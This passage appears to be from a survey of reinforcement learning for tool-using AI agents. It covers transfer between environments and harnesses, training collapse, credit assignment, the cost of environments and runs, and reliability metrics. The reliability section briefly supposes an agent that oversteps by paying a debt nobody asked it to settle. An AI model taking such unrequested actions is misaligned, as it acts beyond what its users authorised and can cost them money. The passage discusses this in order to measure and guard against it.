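Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found worse transfer in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld is a simulated laboratory. Of 18 scores in environments the model had not trained in, 16 fell, and the average change was a loss of six points.

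Liu and colleagues' results may differ from Xi and colleagues' because of the starting models. Both of Liu and colleagues' models had already been trained as agents, one through 20 updates of reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other by imitating examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Some of the transfer in Xi and colleagues' experiments was probably basic skill at working in a loop, which these models already had. A model with more earlier training would then gain less from one more environment and have more existing skill that it could lose. The two teams also used different model families, which could explain part of the difference.

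Liu and colleagues then looked for properties of the environments that might explain which ones did least damage. They measured how much text the agent has to read at each step, and how many steps a task takes, counting each failure as 50 steps:

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per task | Rank for scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
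| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best training environments combine long observations with long tasks. Realism seems to matter less, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did better than ALFWorld, which simulates housework. The model trained in Sokoban didn't do well elsewhere simply because it had learned less in training. When the team doubled the training, the gain on Sokoban itself rose from about 36 points to 68, and the model still did better elsewhere than models trained in WebShop or ALFWorld. But with only four environments, many properties could explain the ranking.

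To test one of the properties directly, the team added irrelevant details to the observations in about half of the rollouts, such as a mention that the wall is blue in a task about slicing an apple. The task, the actions and the reward stayed the same. In all six comparisons, the average score in other environments was one to five points higher with the added details. The score in the training environment never fell by more than four points.

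This is better evidence than the ranking, because only the observations changed. It doesn't quite prove that the extra length helps, since the added text also made the observations more varied. The method did more to limit the damage from training than to improve the model, since only one of the 15 scores in other environments ended above the starting model's.

Earlier imitation also seems to protect the skills it covers and leave others more vulnerable to loss during later training. After training in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell by 56% in the model that had only practised in WebShop, but by 11% in the one that had imitated WebShop examples. After training in WebShop, the Sokoban score barely changed in the first model but fell by 36% in the second, which had not imitated Sokoban examples.

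### A simulated company

The most encouraging result comes from a much larger model. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the 357-billion-parameter GLM 4.6 in a simulated shop that sells computer parts. The agent answers customer-support requests using 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and compatibility rules. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and the reward is the share that the final response meets, as judged by another language model. Training was a single pass over 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task.

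| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same company | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL, several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, simple tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Toolathlon is the most informative of the outside tests because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with customer support. The model's gain there was large compared with the variation between three runs, and the number of tasks it solved in all three rose from 10 to 19 out of 108. τ²-Bench Retail is a weaker test of transfer because its tasks are also customer service for a shop.

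Mehta and colleagues, who work for Corecraft's maker, Surge AI, attribute the transfer to the environment's realism, diversity and expert-written criteria. Their experiment can't separate these causes because they trained only one model and didn't compare Corecraft with a simpler environment. Sokoban's good results are a reason to doubt that realism is essential. Still, the scores show that training in one environment can help a large model in quite different ones.

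### When the harness changes

The harness is also part of the environment, since it determines what the agent reads and which actions it can take. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bai, Song and colleagues built harnesses from five parts: the instructions, the tool interface, the form of the results, the handling of earlier steps and the required workflow. Each part had three versions, for a total of 243 possible harnesses (3^5). Tools, for example, could have plain names, related names or meaningless codes.

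The team trained one model in the plainest harness and another across 18 of the 243, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared equally often. They then tested both in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. These are the scores for a 30-billion-parameter model on a set of office-style tasks:

| Trained in | Plain harness | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
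|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| The plain harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one harness lost 12 points in the new combinations and 14 in Claude Code. Training across 18 harnesses almost eliminated the loss in the new combinations without meaningfully reducing performance in the plain harness. However, the new combinations reuse parts from the training harnesses, so Claude Code is the stricter test. In Claude Code, the model trained across 18 harnesses scored 3.6 points higher than the model trained in one, or 5.8 points higher when averaged over three benchmarks.

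Part of that advantage may come from using the plain harness as the comparison. Bai and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each of three other harnesses alone. The model trained in the plain harness averaged 28.6 in Claude Code, the lowest of the four. The model trained in a harness with renamed tools, decoy tools, cluttered results and a heavily shortened history averaged 36.1, close to the 37.2 from training across 18 harnesses. Like the irrelevant details in Liu and colleagues' experiment, an awkward harness may force a model to rely less on familiar patterns. Training across all 243 harnesses with the same budget did worse than training across the chosen 18.

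Training in the harness that the agent will actually use seems to help most. *OpenForgeRL* tested this with another 30-billion-parameter model on everyday office tasks, using imitation followed by reinforcement learning:

| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points in that harness but only three to five in the other two. Including Codex in the training nearly doubled the Codex score. The last row includes only harnesses used in training, so it doesn't show how well the broader training would transfer to a fourth harness.

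Mixing harnesses during training can also lower a model's score in the original harness. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld and tested it in its original harness. The model scored 49.0% with ordinary GRPO, 46.7% when rollouts from Claude Code were added, and 47.8% when rollouts from four modified versions of the original harness were added instead. On software repairs, both mixtures raised the score slightly.

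The paper's own method uses modified harnesses only when every attempt at a task fails. The model then tries again in versions of the harness designed to prevent particular mistakes, and learns from those attempts instead. After this training, the model scored 56.9% on AppWorld in the original harness, compared with 51.9% when its extra training attempts also used the original harness. The method still outperformed ordinary GRPO when tested in Claude Code and OpenClaw, though scores were lower there.

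Training across harnesses also makes rewards hard to compare, because some harnesses are easier than others. A mediocre rollout in an easy harness could look good beside a skilful one in a hard harness. *ClawGym II* (2026) therefore compares rollouts only with others on the same task in the same harness. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses many minimal harnesses for training, because the parts of commercial harnesses are too closely connected to vary one at a time.

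### Do frozen models cope better?

Frozen models lose points in unfamiliar harnesses too. In *OpenForgeRL*, the untrained model's score is 65% lower in OpenClaw than in ZeroClaw, and the ZeroClaw-trained model's is 68% lower. The trained model loses more points mainly because it starts higher. Large commercial models show similar gaps, as Claude Opus 5 did in Li and colleagues' tests. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini, with no further training, scored 28.1%, 31.0% and 68.3% on the same household tasks in three harnesses.

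A drop in score when a trained model moves to a new harness is therefore weak evidence that training has made it too specialised. Comparing the trained and untrained versions in the new harness is a fairer test. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, training in the plain harness raised the score in Claude Code in 10 of 12 comparisons and lowered it by about a point in the other two. Narrow training hurt performance much more when the whole environment changed, as the results from BabyAI and from Liu and colleagues show.

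A company can avoid some of that damage by using the trained model only for the tasks it was trained on and the original model for everything else. This takes little effort if requests are easy to sort. It won't work if a single long task moves between familiar and unfamiliar software.

### From small models to frontier models

Results from models with 3 or 7 billion parameters are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a frontier model, and sometimes even to whether training helps or hurts. BabyAI training raised one Qwen model's WebShop score by 13 points and lowered another's by 18, though one is only a little more than twice the size of the other. Laskar and colleagues' results on transfer between collections of tool calls also varied widely across models.

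Developers such as NVIDIA train frontier models in many environments and harnesses at once, so an unfamiliar shop or office app may resemble something the models have already practised on. The small-model experiments mostly measure what happens when a model specialises in one environment after little or no practice in others. Their results are therefore more relevant to a company that trains a small model on its own software than to the broad training of frontier models.

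Corecraft's model is closer to frontier models. Its gains on outside tests ranged from about a sixth to about two-thirds of its gain on Corecraft's own tasks, compared with about a twelfth for Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. Model size may explain the difference, but so may the choice of tests, because Corecraft's outside tests had more in common with its training than household chores have with online shopping. Nobody has put a small model through the same training and tests, which would help separate the two explanations.

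The finding that training helps most in the environment where it takes place is likely to hold for models of any size. It is difficult to measure how much of the benefit carries over to new environments in closed models, because their developers rarely publish a full list of training environments. A high score on a new benchmark could reflect transfer or practice on something very similar. A better experiment would start with a large model whose training environments are public, train it in one more, and test the original and the newly trained version in environments that neither has seen.

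## Practical difficulties of interactive training

Many training runs never produce a skill that could carry over to a new app. The agent may succeed too rarely to learn anything, or the model may collapse halfway through the run. Even when the method works, somebody has to build the environment and pay for thousands of attempts in it.

### When almost every attempt fails

Under a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%. In a batch of 32 such tasks, only two or three would have a successful attempt.

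Tasks that are too easy waste rollouts in the same way:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with identical scores |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Increasing the number of attempts per task to 64 would take eight times the compute, and at a 1% success rate, 53% of groups would still contain no success. Changing the reward or the starting model usually takes less compute. A partial reward, such as AppWorld's share of tests passed, distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. Imitation can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld's simulated household chores. Fine-tuning the model on high-scoring rollouts before GRPO raised its final success rate by about 21 percentage points.

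Another remedy is a curriculum, which matches practice tasks to the agent's current ability. *Qwen-CUA* uses a simple version that tries each task eight times, but this would miss 92% of the tasks that the model solves 1% of the time. A task at the right level early in training may also become too easy later.

*SENTINEL*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), therefore creates new tasks during training. A language model reads a sample of recent failures and looks for repeated mistakes, such as choosing the wrong version of a product. Given a second prompt, a model then writes tasks that test this weakness. It starts from a sequence of tool calls known to work and writes a customer's request to fit it, so each task has a solution. The agent practises on these tasks along with the old ones, and its new failures are used to create the next set.

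The team tested this on the retail conversations in τ²-Bench with another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After training on general tasks | After training with *SENTINEL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 74.3% | 68.1% | 78.1% |

Practising on general tasks made the fine-tuned model worse, possibly because it fell into loops of repeated tool calls. The table also shows that imitation alone improved the original model almost as much as *SENTINEL* did. These results are good evidence for choosing tasks carefully. However, both starting models already solved about two-thirds of the tasks or more, so the results are weak evidence about a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Such a model would probably need easier tasks rather than more tasks like the ones it fails.

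Many developers also discard any group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, but this can reduce performance. When *ARLArena* added such a filter to GRPO, success on ALFWorld fell from 62.4% to 49.6%. Early in training, many groups failed because the model broke the required output format, and penalties for those errors were teaching it the format. The filter removed those groups before the model could learn from them.

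### Which action earned the score?

If one of an agent's 40 actions sends money to the wrong person, GRPO penalizes all 40 equally. Longer tasks require more rollouts to average out these misplaced penalties, and each rollout takes more compute.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, assign credit more finely by showing the model the correct solution after the attempt. For each token the model wrote, they compute

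d_t = log p(x_t | h_t) − log p(x_t | h_t, solution)

where x_t is the token and h_t is everything before it. If the solution makes the payment to the gym acquaintance look much less likely, d_t is large there. It stays small for the opening search, which is sensible either way. This is the reverse of the advantage in Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation, but *GEAR* uses it only to adjust the ordinary GRPO advantage:

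1. Rescale the values of d_t within each rollout to run from 0 to 1.
2. When a value exceeds 0.1, start a segment there. End it when the model's uncertainty about the next token rises to more than 1.5 times its level at the start. Every token in the segment gets the first token's value, because a bad decision usually covers several tokens.
3. In a failed rollout, multiply each token's advantage by 0.9 + 0.2d_t. In a successful one, multiply it by 1.1 − 0.2d_t.

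In the earlier example, the rollout with the misdirected payment got a GRPO advantage of −1.41. With *GEAR*, the tokens naming the wrong recipient could get −1.55 and those in the opening search −1.27, so training would still discourage the search, but slightly less than with GRPO.

On ToolSandbox, a test of tasks that need several tool calls, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.383 when trained with GRPO and 0.537 when trained with *GEAR*. That is a surprisingly large gain for a method that changes no token's advantage by more than 10%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained less, about eight points on ToolSandbox and under three when its training mixed tool use with mathematics. The gain also depends heavily on where segments start. On a mathematics test, starting a new segment at each tool call removed about nine-tenths of the gain.

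*GEAR* also needs a correct solution for every training task, while many environments have only a program that checks the result. GiGPO, a method tested in *ARLArena*, needs no solutions because it compares different actions that the agent took from the same state. It raised success on ALFWorld from 62.4% to 81.1%, but success on WebShop and Sokoban fell by about one point each. Finer credit assignment can help, but nobody has yet shown a version that helps in every environment.

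### When training collapses

A model trained on its own rollouts can get stuck repeating itself. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this problem, trained small Qwen models on simple games. When choosing between two gambles, the models at first gave varied reasons, but later they used the same phrases nearly every time. The paper calls this the "Echo Trap". Once a phrase earns a reward, training makes it more likely, so it appears in more of the next rollouts and gets rewarded again.

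Warning signs often appear before a collapse. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice, the spread of scores dropped sharply at update 40, and the average score collapsed at update 90. Training only on the 75% of tasks with the most varied scores delayed the collapse from about update 100 to 140, and training on only the top half prevented it for the length of the run. This filtering worked better with PPO than with GRPO. The models in these games had only half a billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on WebShop didn't collapse, so the results don't show how often larger models would fail this way.

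A follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), found that checking for repetition isn't enough, because a model can vary its wording while ignoring the task. It might write some version of "I should gather the details and then proceed carefully" for both the Maui errand and a request to tidy a playlist. The researchers tested for this by using the model's own probabilities to guess which task had produced each piece of reasoning. Their guesses became less accurate well before success rates fell. Across training runs, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations. Because 0.39 is only a moderate correlation, the measure is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

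*RAGEN-2* traces this "template collapse" to tasks on which the model's attempts receive similar scores. Many training objectives include terms that keep the model close to its starting version or keep its output varied. These terms are equally strong on every task, so when the scores barely differ, the terms can outweigh the reward and gradually remove whatever made the reasoning specific to the task.

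With PPO, dropping the task instances whose scores varied least raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks by about seven points. With GRPO, it raised the success rate on three of the four tasks but lowered it on FrozenLake by three points. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the researchers made FrozenLake's outcomes almost entirely random, since varied scores then mostly reflect luck. Filtering worked badly in *ARLArena*, which suggests waiting to filter until the model has learned the output format.

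#### Failures that push too hard

*ARLArena* is the most useful of these studies for someone choosing an algorithm, because it changes one part of the method at a time. The limit on how far each update can move the model made the largest difference. These are the success rates on ALFWorld:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with the usual limit on each token | 62.4% |
| A smooth limit on each token | 25.2% |
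| The smooth limit, leaving out failures the model has moved away from | 76.9% |
| One limit for each whole response | 78.6% |
| SAMPO, the paper's combined method | 92.7% |

With the smooth limit, the model learned quickly at first but collapsed around update 130. The collapse came mostly from failed attempts that the model had already become unlikely to repeat. Suppose a token in a failed rollout had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote it and has a probability of 0.05 now. The usual limit stops lowering the probability at 0.24, but the smooth one keeps lowering it. The lost probability goes to other tokens, which may be no better. As the collapse began, the model's output stopped following the required format. Leaving out whole failed responses once the model had moved too far from them fixed most of these problems.

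SAMPO combines the limit on whole responses with GiGPO's finer credit assignment and the filter for uninformative groups. Adding only the filter made GRPO worse, so these parts have to be tested together. SAMPO scored 92.7% on ALFWorld, far above the 51.6% that GPT-5.2 scored as a frozen agent, though GPT-5.2 had no practice in ALFWorld or notes from it.

The ranking of the limits may not hold for other models. *Qwen-CUA* used a similar smooth limit on a model about 100 times larger, and the model's scores rose for 800 updates. Whichever algorithm developers use, they should probably save copies of the model throughout training and watch for warning signs.

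#### Rollouts from an outdated model

PPO's limit on policy changes only partly solves the problem of making several updates from one batch of rollouts. On ALFWorld, *ARLArena* varied how many groups of rollouts the model produced before each round of updates. Success was 60.8% with eight groups, 58.4% with 16 and 52.7% with 32. On AIME 2024, the share of problems solved in one attempt fell from 27.0% to 19.5% as the batches grew.

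The obvious remedy is to collect smaller batches more often, but this slows training because the chips that update the weights sit idle for longer until new attempts arrive.

#### When the model forgets how to call a tool

A collapsed model may still have the skill it seems to have lost. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on conversations that need several tool calls. The harness uses special markers in the model's output to identify where a call begins and where the model's turn ends. During training, these markers began to appear in the wrong places, until the model mostly wrote the marker that opens a call and then immediately the one that ends its turn. GRPO-trained models still performed relatively well when the researchers tested them with a different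 format.

Fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in this model. In a newer 1.7-billion-parameter model, it led to much better scores, though training sometimes still collapsed later. Alternating between the two methods was also more stable, but Hao and colleagues found that it weakened performance on unfamiliar formats and content.

Researchers also disagree about why training collapses. Besides template collapse, *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists credit assignment as an explanation. Good and bad rollouts often contain the same tool calls, so penalizing a failed rollout can also suppress the correct actions in it. These explanations are compatible, and several of the problems could easily occur in one run.

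### Building somewhere to practise

An agent can't practise on a live payment service such as Venmo, because each mistaken payment would cost money and change the starting balance for the next attempt. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives cost, safety, privacy and the difficulty of repeating an experiment as reasons to use artificial environments. Building these environments by hand is also expensive, and they cover only the situations their builders thought of.

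OpenEnv is an open-source project that gives such environments a common interface. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), by the project's maintainers, describes three main commands that the training software uses. `reset()` starts a new attempt, `step()` carries out an action and returns the result and any reward, and `state()` reports the environment's current condition. For the Maui errand, `reset()` would have to restore the unpaid debts, the messages and the account balances. The common interface makes an environment easier to reuse, but its builder still has to make sure it behaves correctly and scores attempts correctly.

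Small changes in how tasks are worded can greatly affect the results. Calendar Gym, an OpenEnv environment from the company Turing, tests whether an agent can schedule meetings without full access to other people's calendars. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. People at work rarely use calendar identifiers, so an environment that always supplied them would overstate how useful the agent is and give it no practice with the kind of task it fails more often. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, more than half of the failures involved badly formed arguments in tool calls rather than the wrong tool. Better tool descriptions or an automatic check might fix some of these errors without any training.

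Scoring programs also crash. While training a model to paint watercolours with code, OpenEnv maintainer Sergio Paniego found that a painting got a score of 0 whenever the scorer was unavailable. If an agent makes four correct attempts and the scorer crashes on the last, the recorded scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The last attempt then has a leave-one-out advantage of −1, so training discourages a correct solution. Paniego changed the software to record no score in such cases and left those attempts out of the group.

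Prices for environments vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that website copies built for training often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Generating environments automatically can be far cheaper. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a highest cost of $11.80 per environment, for software engineering. Website copies and generated coding environments are very different products, but the price difference explains the interest in having models build environments.

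#### Letting the model play the environment

*EnvACE*, by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), goes further by removing the external environment from training. The model writes a tool call, simulates the software's reply, and chooses its next action based on that reply. At the end, a checker or another language model scores the whole attempt, and GRPO updates the model on both writing actions and simulating replies. The method computes advantages separately for actions and replies.

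An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 36.7% on τ²-Bench, against 31.2% with ordinary GRPO and 30.0% without training. The test used the benchmark's own tools, so what the model learned carried over beyond the environments it had imagined. However, two other trained models of the same size scored 38.5% on τ²-Bench, one using constructed environments and the other a separate simulator. *EnvACE* scored 46.8% on a test of financial tools, against 43.7% for the best rival method tested there. Its average across τ²-Bench and two other benchmarks was also slightly higher, at 32.9% against 32.5%. Imagined environments therefore look like a substitute for constructed ones that needs fewer resources, but they are not clearly better.

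The main weakness of *EnvACE* is that a model can't simulate a rule it has never encountered. If a payment app rejects amounts without two decimal places, the model might imagine that the app accepts "$110" and learn to leave the decimals out. Both roles also receive a higher reward when the attempt succeeds, which could favour unrealistically helpful replies. Xu and colleagues warn that the imagined replies are predictions rather than facts, and advise keeping real execution and checks wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The method is probably least useful for a company's undocumented software, which is also where the case for further training is strongest.

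### What a training run costs

A modest training run with 100 updates, 32 tasks per update and eight attempts per task requires 25,600 attempts. At five minutes each, they take 2,133 hours of environment time. If all 256 attempts for an update run at once, the acting takes only about eight hours in total. But attempts vary in length, and if each update has to wait 20 minutes for its slowest attempt, the total rises to 33 hours.

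*Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that ran training experiments for 104 hours. Waiting for the longest rollouts left chips almost idle for 155 chip-hours, about 12% of the time spent on GRPO. The software could start the next update without the slow rollouts and use them later, but they would then come from an outdated model. A developer has to choose between paying for idle chips and accepting some of the losses that *ARLArena* measured.

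Small delays also add up. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a difference of 19 seconds per 150-step rollout between ways of running the environment. This amounts to 135 hours of machine time over 25,600 rollouts, and almost 5,300 hours over a million. Crashes add more. If a share f of attempts fails for technical reasons, each usable attempt takes 1/(1 − f) times as much machine time, or 25% more when f is 20%.

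The chips usually cost more than the environment's machines. Published figures for complete runs differ by a factor of more than 200. The last column uses *Athanor*'s price of $3.49 per chip-hour, which may not match what these teams paid:

| Training run | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter agent | 288 | $1,000 |
| 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent | 23,040 | $80,000 |
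| 397-billion-parameter computer-use agent | 61,440 | $214,000 |

The first figure comes from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and the other two from *CUA-Gym* (2026). The computer-use runs each made 1,000 updates and had 2,000 virtual machines available, which the software restored to a clean state after every attempt. Most of their cost came from rollouts, and the chips that update the weights were often idle.

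These prices cover one successful run, but a team also pays for runs that collapse, comparing settings and testing the results. In *Athanor*'s experiments, evaluation took 22% of the available chip time. A small company could easily afford the 8-billion-parameter run, but probably not several attempts at the largest one.

### Which problems does learned context avoid?

A developer who improves a model's notes instead of its weights can't corrupt the markers the model uses for tool calls and doesn't have to rent chips for training. Notes can collapse too, as Dynamic Cheatsheet's did on AppWorld, but restoring an earlier file takes seconds. Outdated rollouts also matter less, because a fact about a payment app stays true whichever version of the agent discovered it.

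Sparse rewards are a smaller problem for learned context. A model that writes notes can learn from one error message why all eight attempts failed, whereas GRPO would learn nothing from eight equal scores. But after a reply like ALFWorld's "Nothing happens", the model would have to guess the cause. Written notes can also help with credit assignment by identifying the one bad payment among 40 actions, but a diagnosis that blames the wrong action can put a misleading rule into every later prompt.

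Both approaches need an environment that resets properly and tests that work. A crashed scorer could produce a false note in learned context, just as it produces a false advantage in training, though a person is more likely to spot the false note. Learned context usually needs fewer rollouts. At five minutes each, GEPA's average of about 3,900 rollouts would take 328 hours, compared with 2,133 hours for the modest training run. Longer prompts offset some of that saving, because the developer pays for them every time the agent runs.

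## Which agents behave more reliably?

A company that has paid for a training run, or for weeks of work on an agent's notes, still has to decide whether to let the agent act unsupervised. The success rate is a poor guide. If an agent completes 90% of errands like paying Alice, the company also needs to know whether it fails on the same errands every time, whether anyone would notice a wrong payment, and whether it ever does things nobody asked for.

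People can mean at least three things by a reliable agent: it succeeds every time, it fails in ways that are easy to see and repair, or it stays within what the user asked. An agent can have one of these qualities without another. For example, an agent that pays Alice correctly in every test is consistent, but it oversteps if it also settles an old debt to someone else without being asked.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar division, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They ran 15 commercial models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall.

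### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step, r the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

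(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps in a 50-step task, repairing half the mistakes raises its success rate from 61% to 78%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 95%. Repairing mistakes can therefore help as much as making fewer of them, as long as the mistakes can be undone.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested which of the two training improves. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after GRPO on FrozenLake, the ice-crossing game, and on programming problems that allow several tries. In both, a program can score each action as well as the final result. The researchers put the two versions in identical situations and had each propose 16 actions. They then repeated the test just after inserting a wrong action:

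| Measure | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after an error where the trained model acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Tasks completed after an error, untrained | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Tasks completed after an error, trained | 51.3% | 38.5% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's actions were on average no better than the untrained model's. The trained model's advantage came from recovering after errors and from the later stages of long attempts. On the programming problems, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 during training, while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.10.

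An agent that relies on recovering from its mistakes needs enough turns to do so. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the turn limit, the trained model's lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Relying on recovery matters little for a programmer whose tests will catch a bad edit, but it matters a lot for irreversible actions such as payments.

The pattern may not hold for every agent, because the model was small and the errors researchers insert may differ from those a model makes by itself. LOOP's larger model made fewer code errors per turn after training on AppWorld, so training can improve individual steps too. Zhu and colleagues also found two partial remedies. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value made the model much less dependent on extra turns, but most real tasks have no such values. Varying the turn limit during training improved results across different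 limits and reduced the decline in step quality.

### Succeeding every time

Even strong models often fail tasks they have completed in other attempts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed only 12 of them every time. When several models repeated the same 50 tasks, scores varied on 18% of the tasks for a GPT Sol model and 46% for a Claude Sonnet model.

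Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2p − 1)². With five attempts, consistency is 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It is also 1 for five failures, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions in data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt on one group of 18 tasks, so its consistency on them was 1.

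Training on results generally seems to make agents succeed more consistently. LOOP nearly tripled its model's score on AppWorld's scenario measure, which requires success on three variants of a task. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mainly increased the share of problems that a model answered correctly in all 16 attempts.

*KARL* (2026) trained search agents and tracked individual questions through one round of reinforcement learning. The original model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered some questions correctly in only some of its 16 attempts, and the trained model got 33.3% of these right every time. Of the questions the original model always got right, the trained model got only 6.4% wrong at least once. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly gets all 16 attempts right only 44% of the time, so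 the question could easily move between the two groups without any training. Running the untrained model twice would show how much movement to expect from chance.

The customer-service experiment in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* gives a more direct comparison with learned context. On retail tasks, new rules and trained weights raised success on single attempts about equally, but only the trained weights raised the rate of success on all four attempts. On airline tasks, the trained weights did worse on single attempts and slightly better on all four. One explanation is that a written rule helps only when the model applies it, and training makes the model apply it more consistently. However, the differences are only a few tasks, and the model was trained with the rules in its context.

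#### Training that makes an agent less consistent

The choice of reward can decide whether training helps at all. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on airline customer service. They tested it on 50 new tasks, with four attempts at each:

| Training | Success on one attempt | Success on all four |
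|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | – |
| GRPO, rewarding only the outcome | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Separate credit for each turn, rewarding only the outcome | 68.0% | 44.0% |
| The same, with extra rewards chosen by intuition | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| The same, with extra rewards based on data | 69.5% | 53.0% |

The rewards chosen by intuition gave the agent 0.3 for each lookup, such as reading a customer's reservation. But lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so their number did not help predict whether the agent would succeed. The revised rewards gave nothing for lookups and penalised wrong changes to the database.

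Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap between the third and fourth rows not to the rewards but to a lower learning rate, which makes each update change the weights less. They give no four-attempt score for the untrained model, so the table can't show how much training improved its consistency. The 53% score may be an average of several evaluations, because one set of four attempts at 50 tasks can only give a multiple of 2%.

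Still, the agent's failures seem to be concentrated in particular tasks. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 69.5% success rate would succeed on all four attempts at a task about 23% of the time, less than half the reported figure. A company could look for the tasks the agent often fails and send them to a person.

Models trained by imitation show a similar gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *LOGIGEN* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on recorded examples succeeded in 81.6% of single attempts at retail tasks, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 56.1% of tasks.

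Trained agents can also lose their advantage when customers are difficult. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests agents on simulated users who express emotions. Two agent-training methods, AReaL and SPADE, left models of every size scoring below their untrained versions. A third method, Tracer, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 24.4% to 38.1% on single attempts, and from 8.4% to 19.8% when it had to succeed three times in a row. An agent trained only with calm, cooperative customers may need testing with upset ones before anyone relies on it.

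### Inventing tools and results

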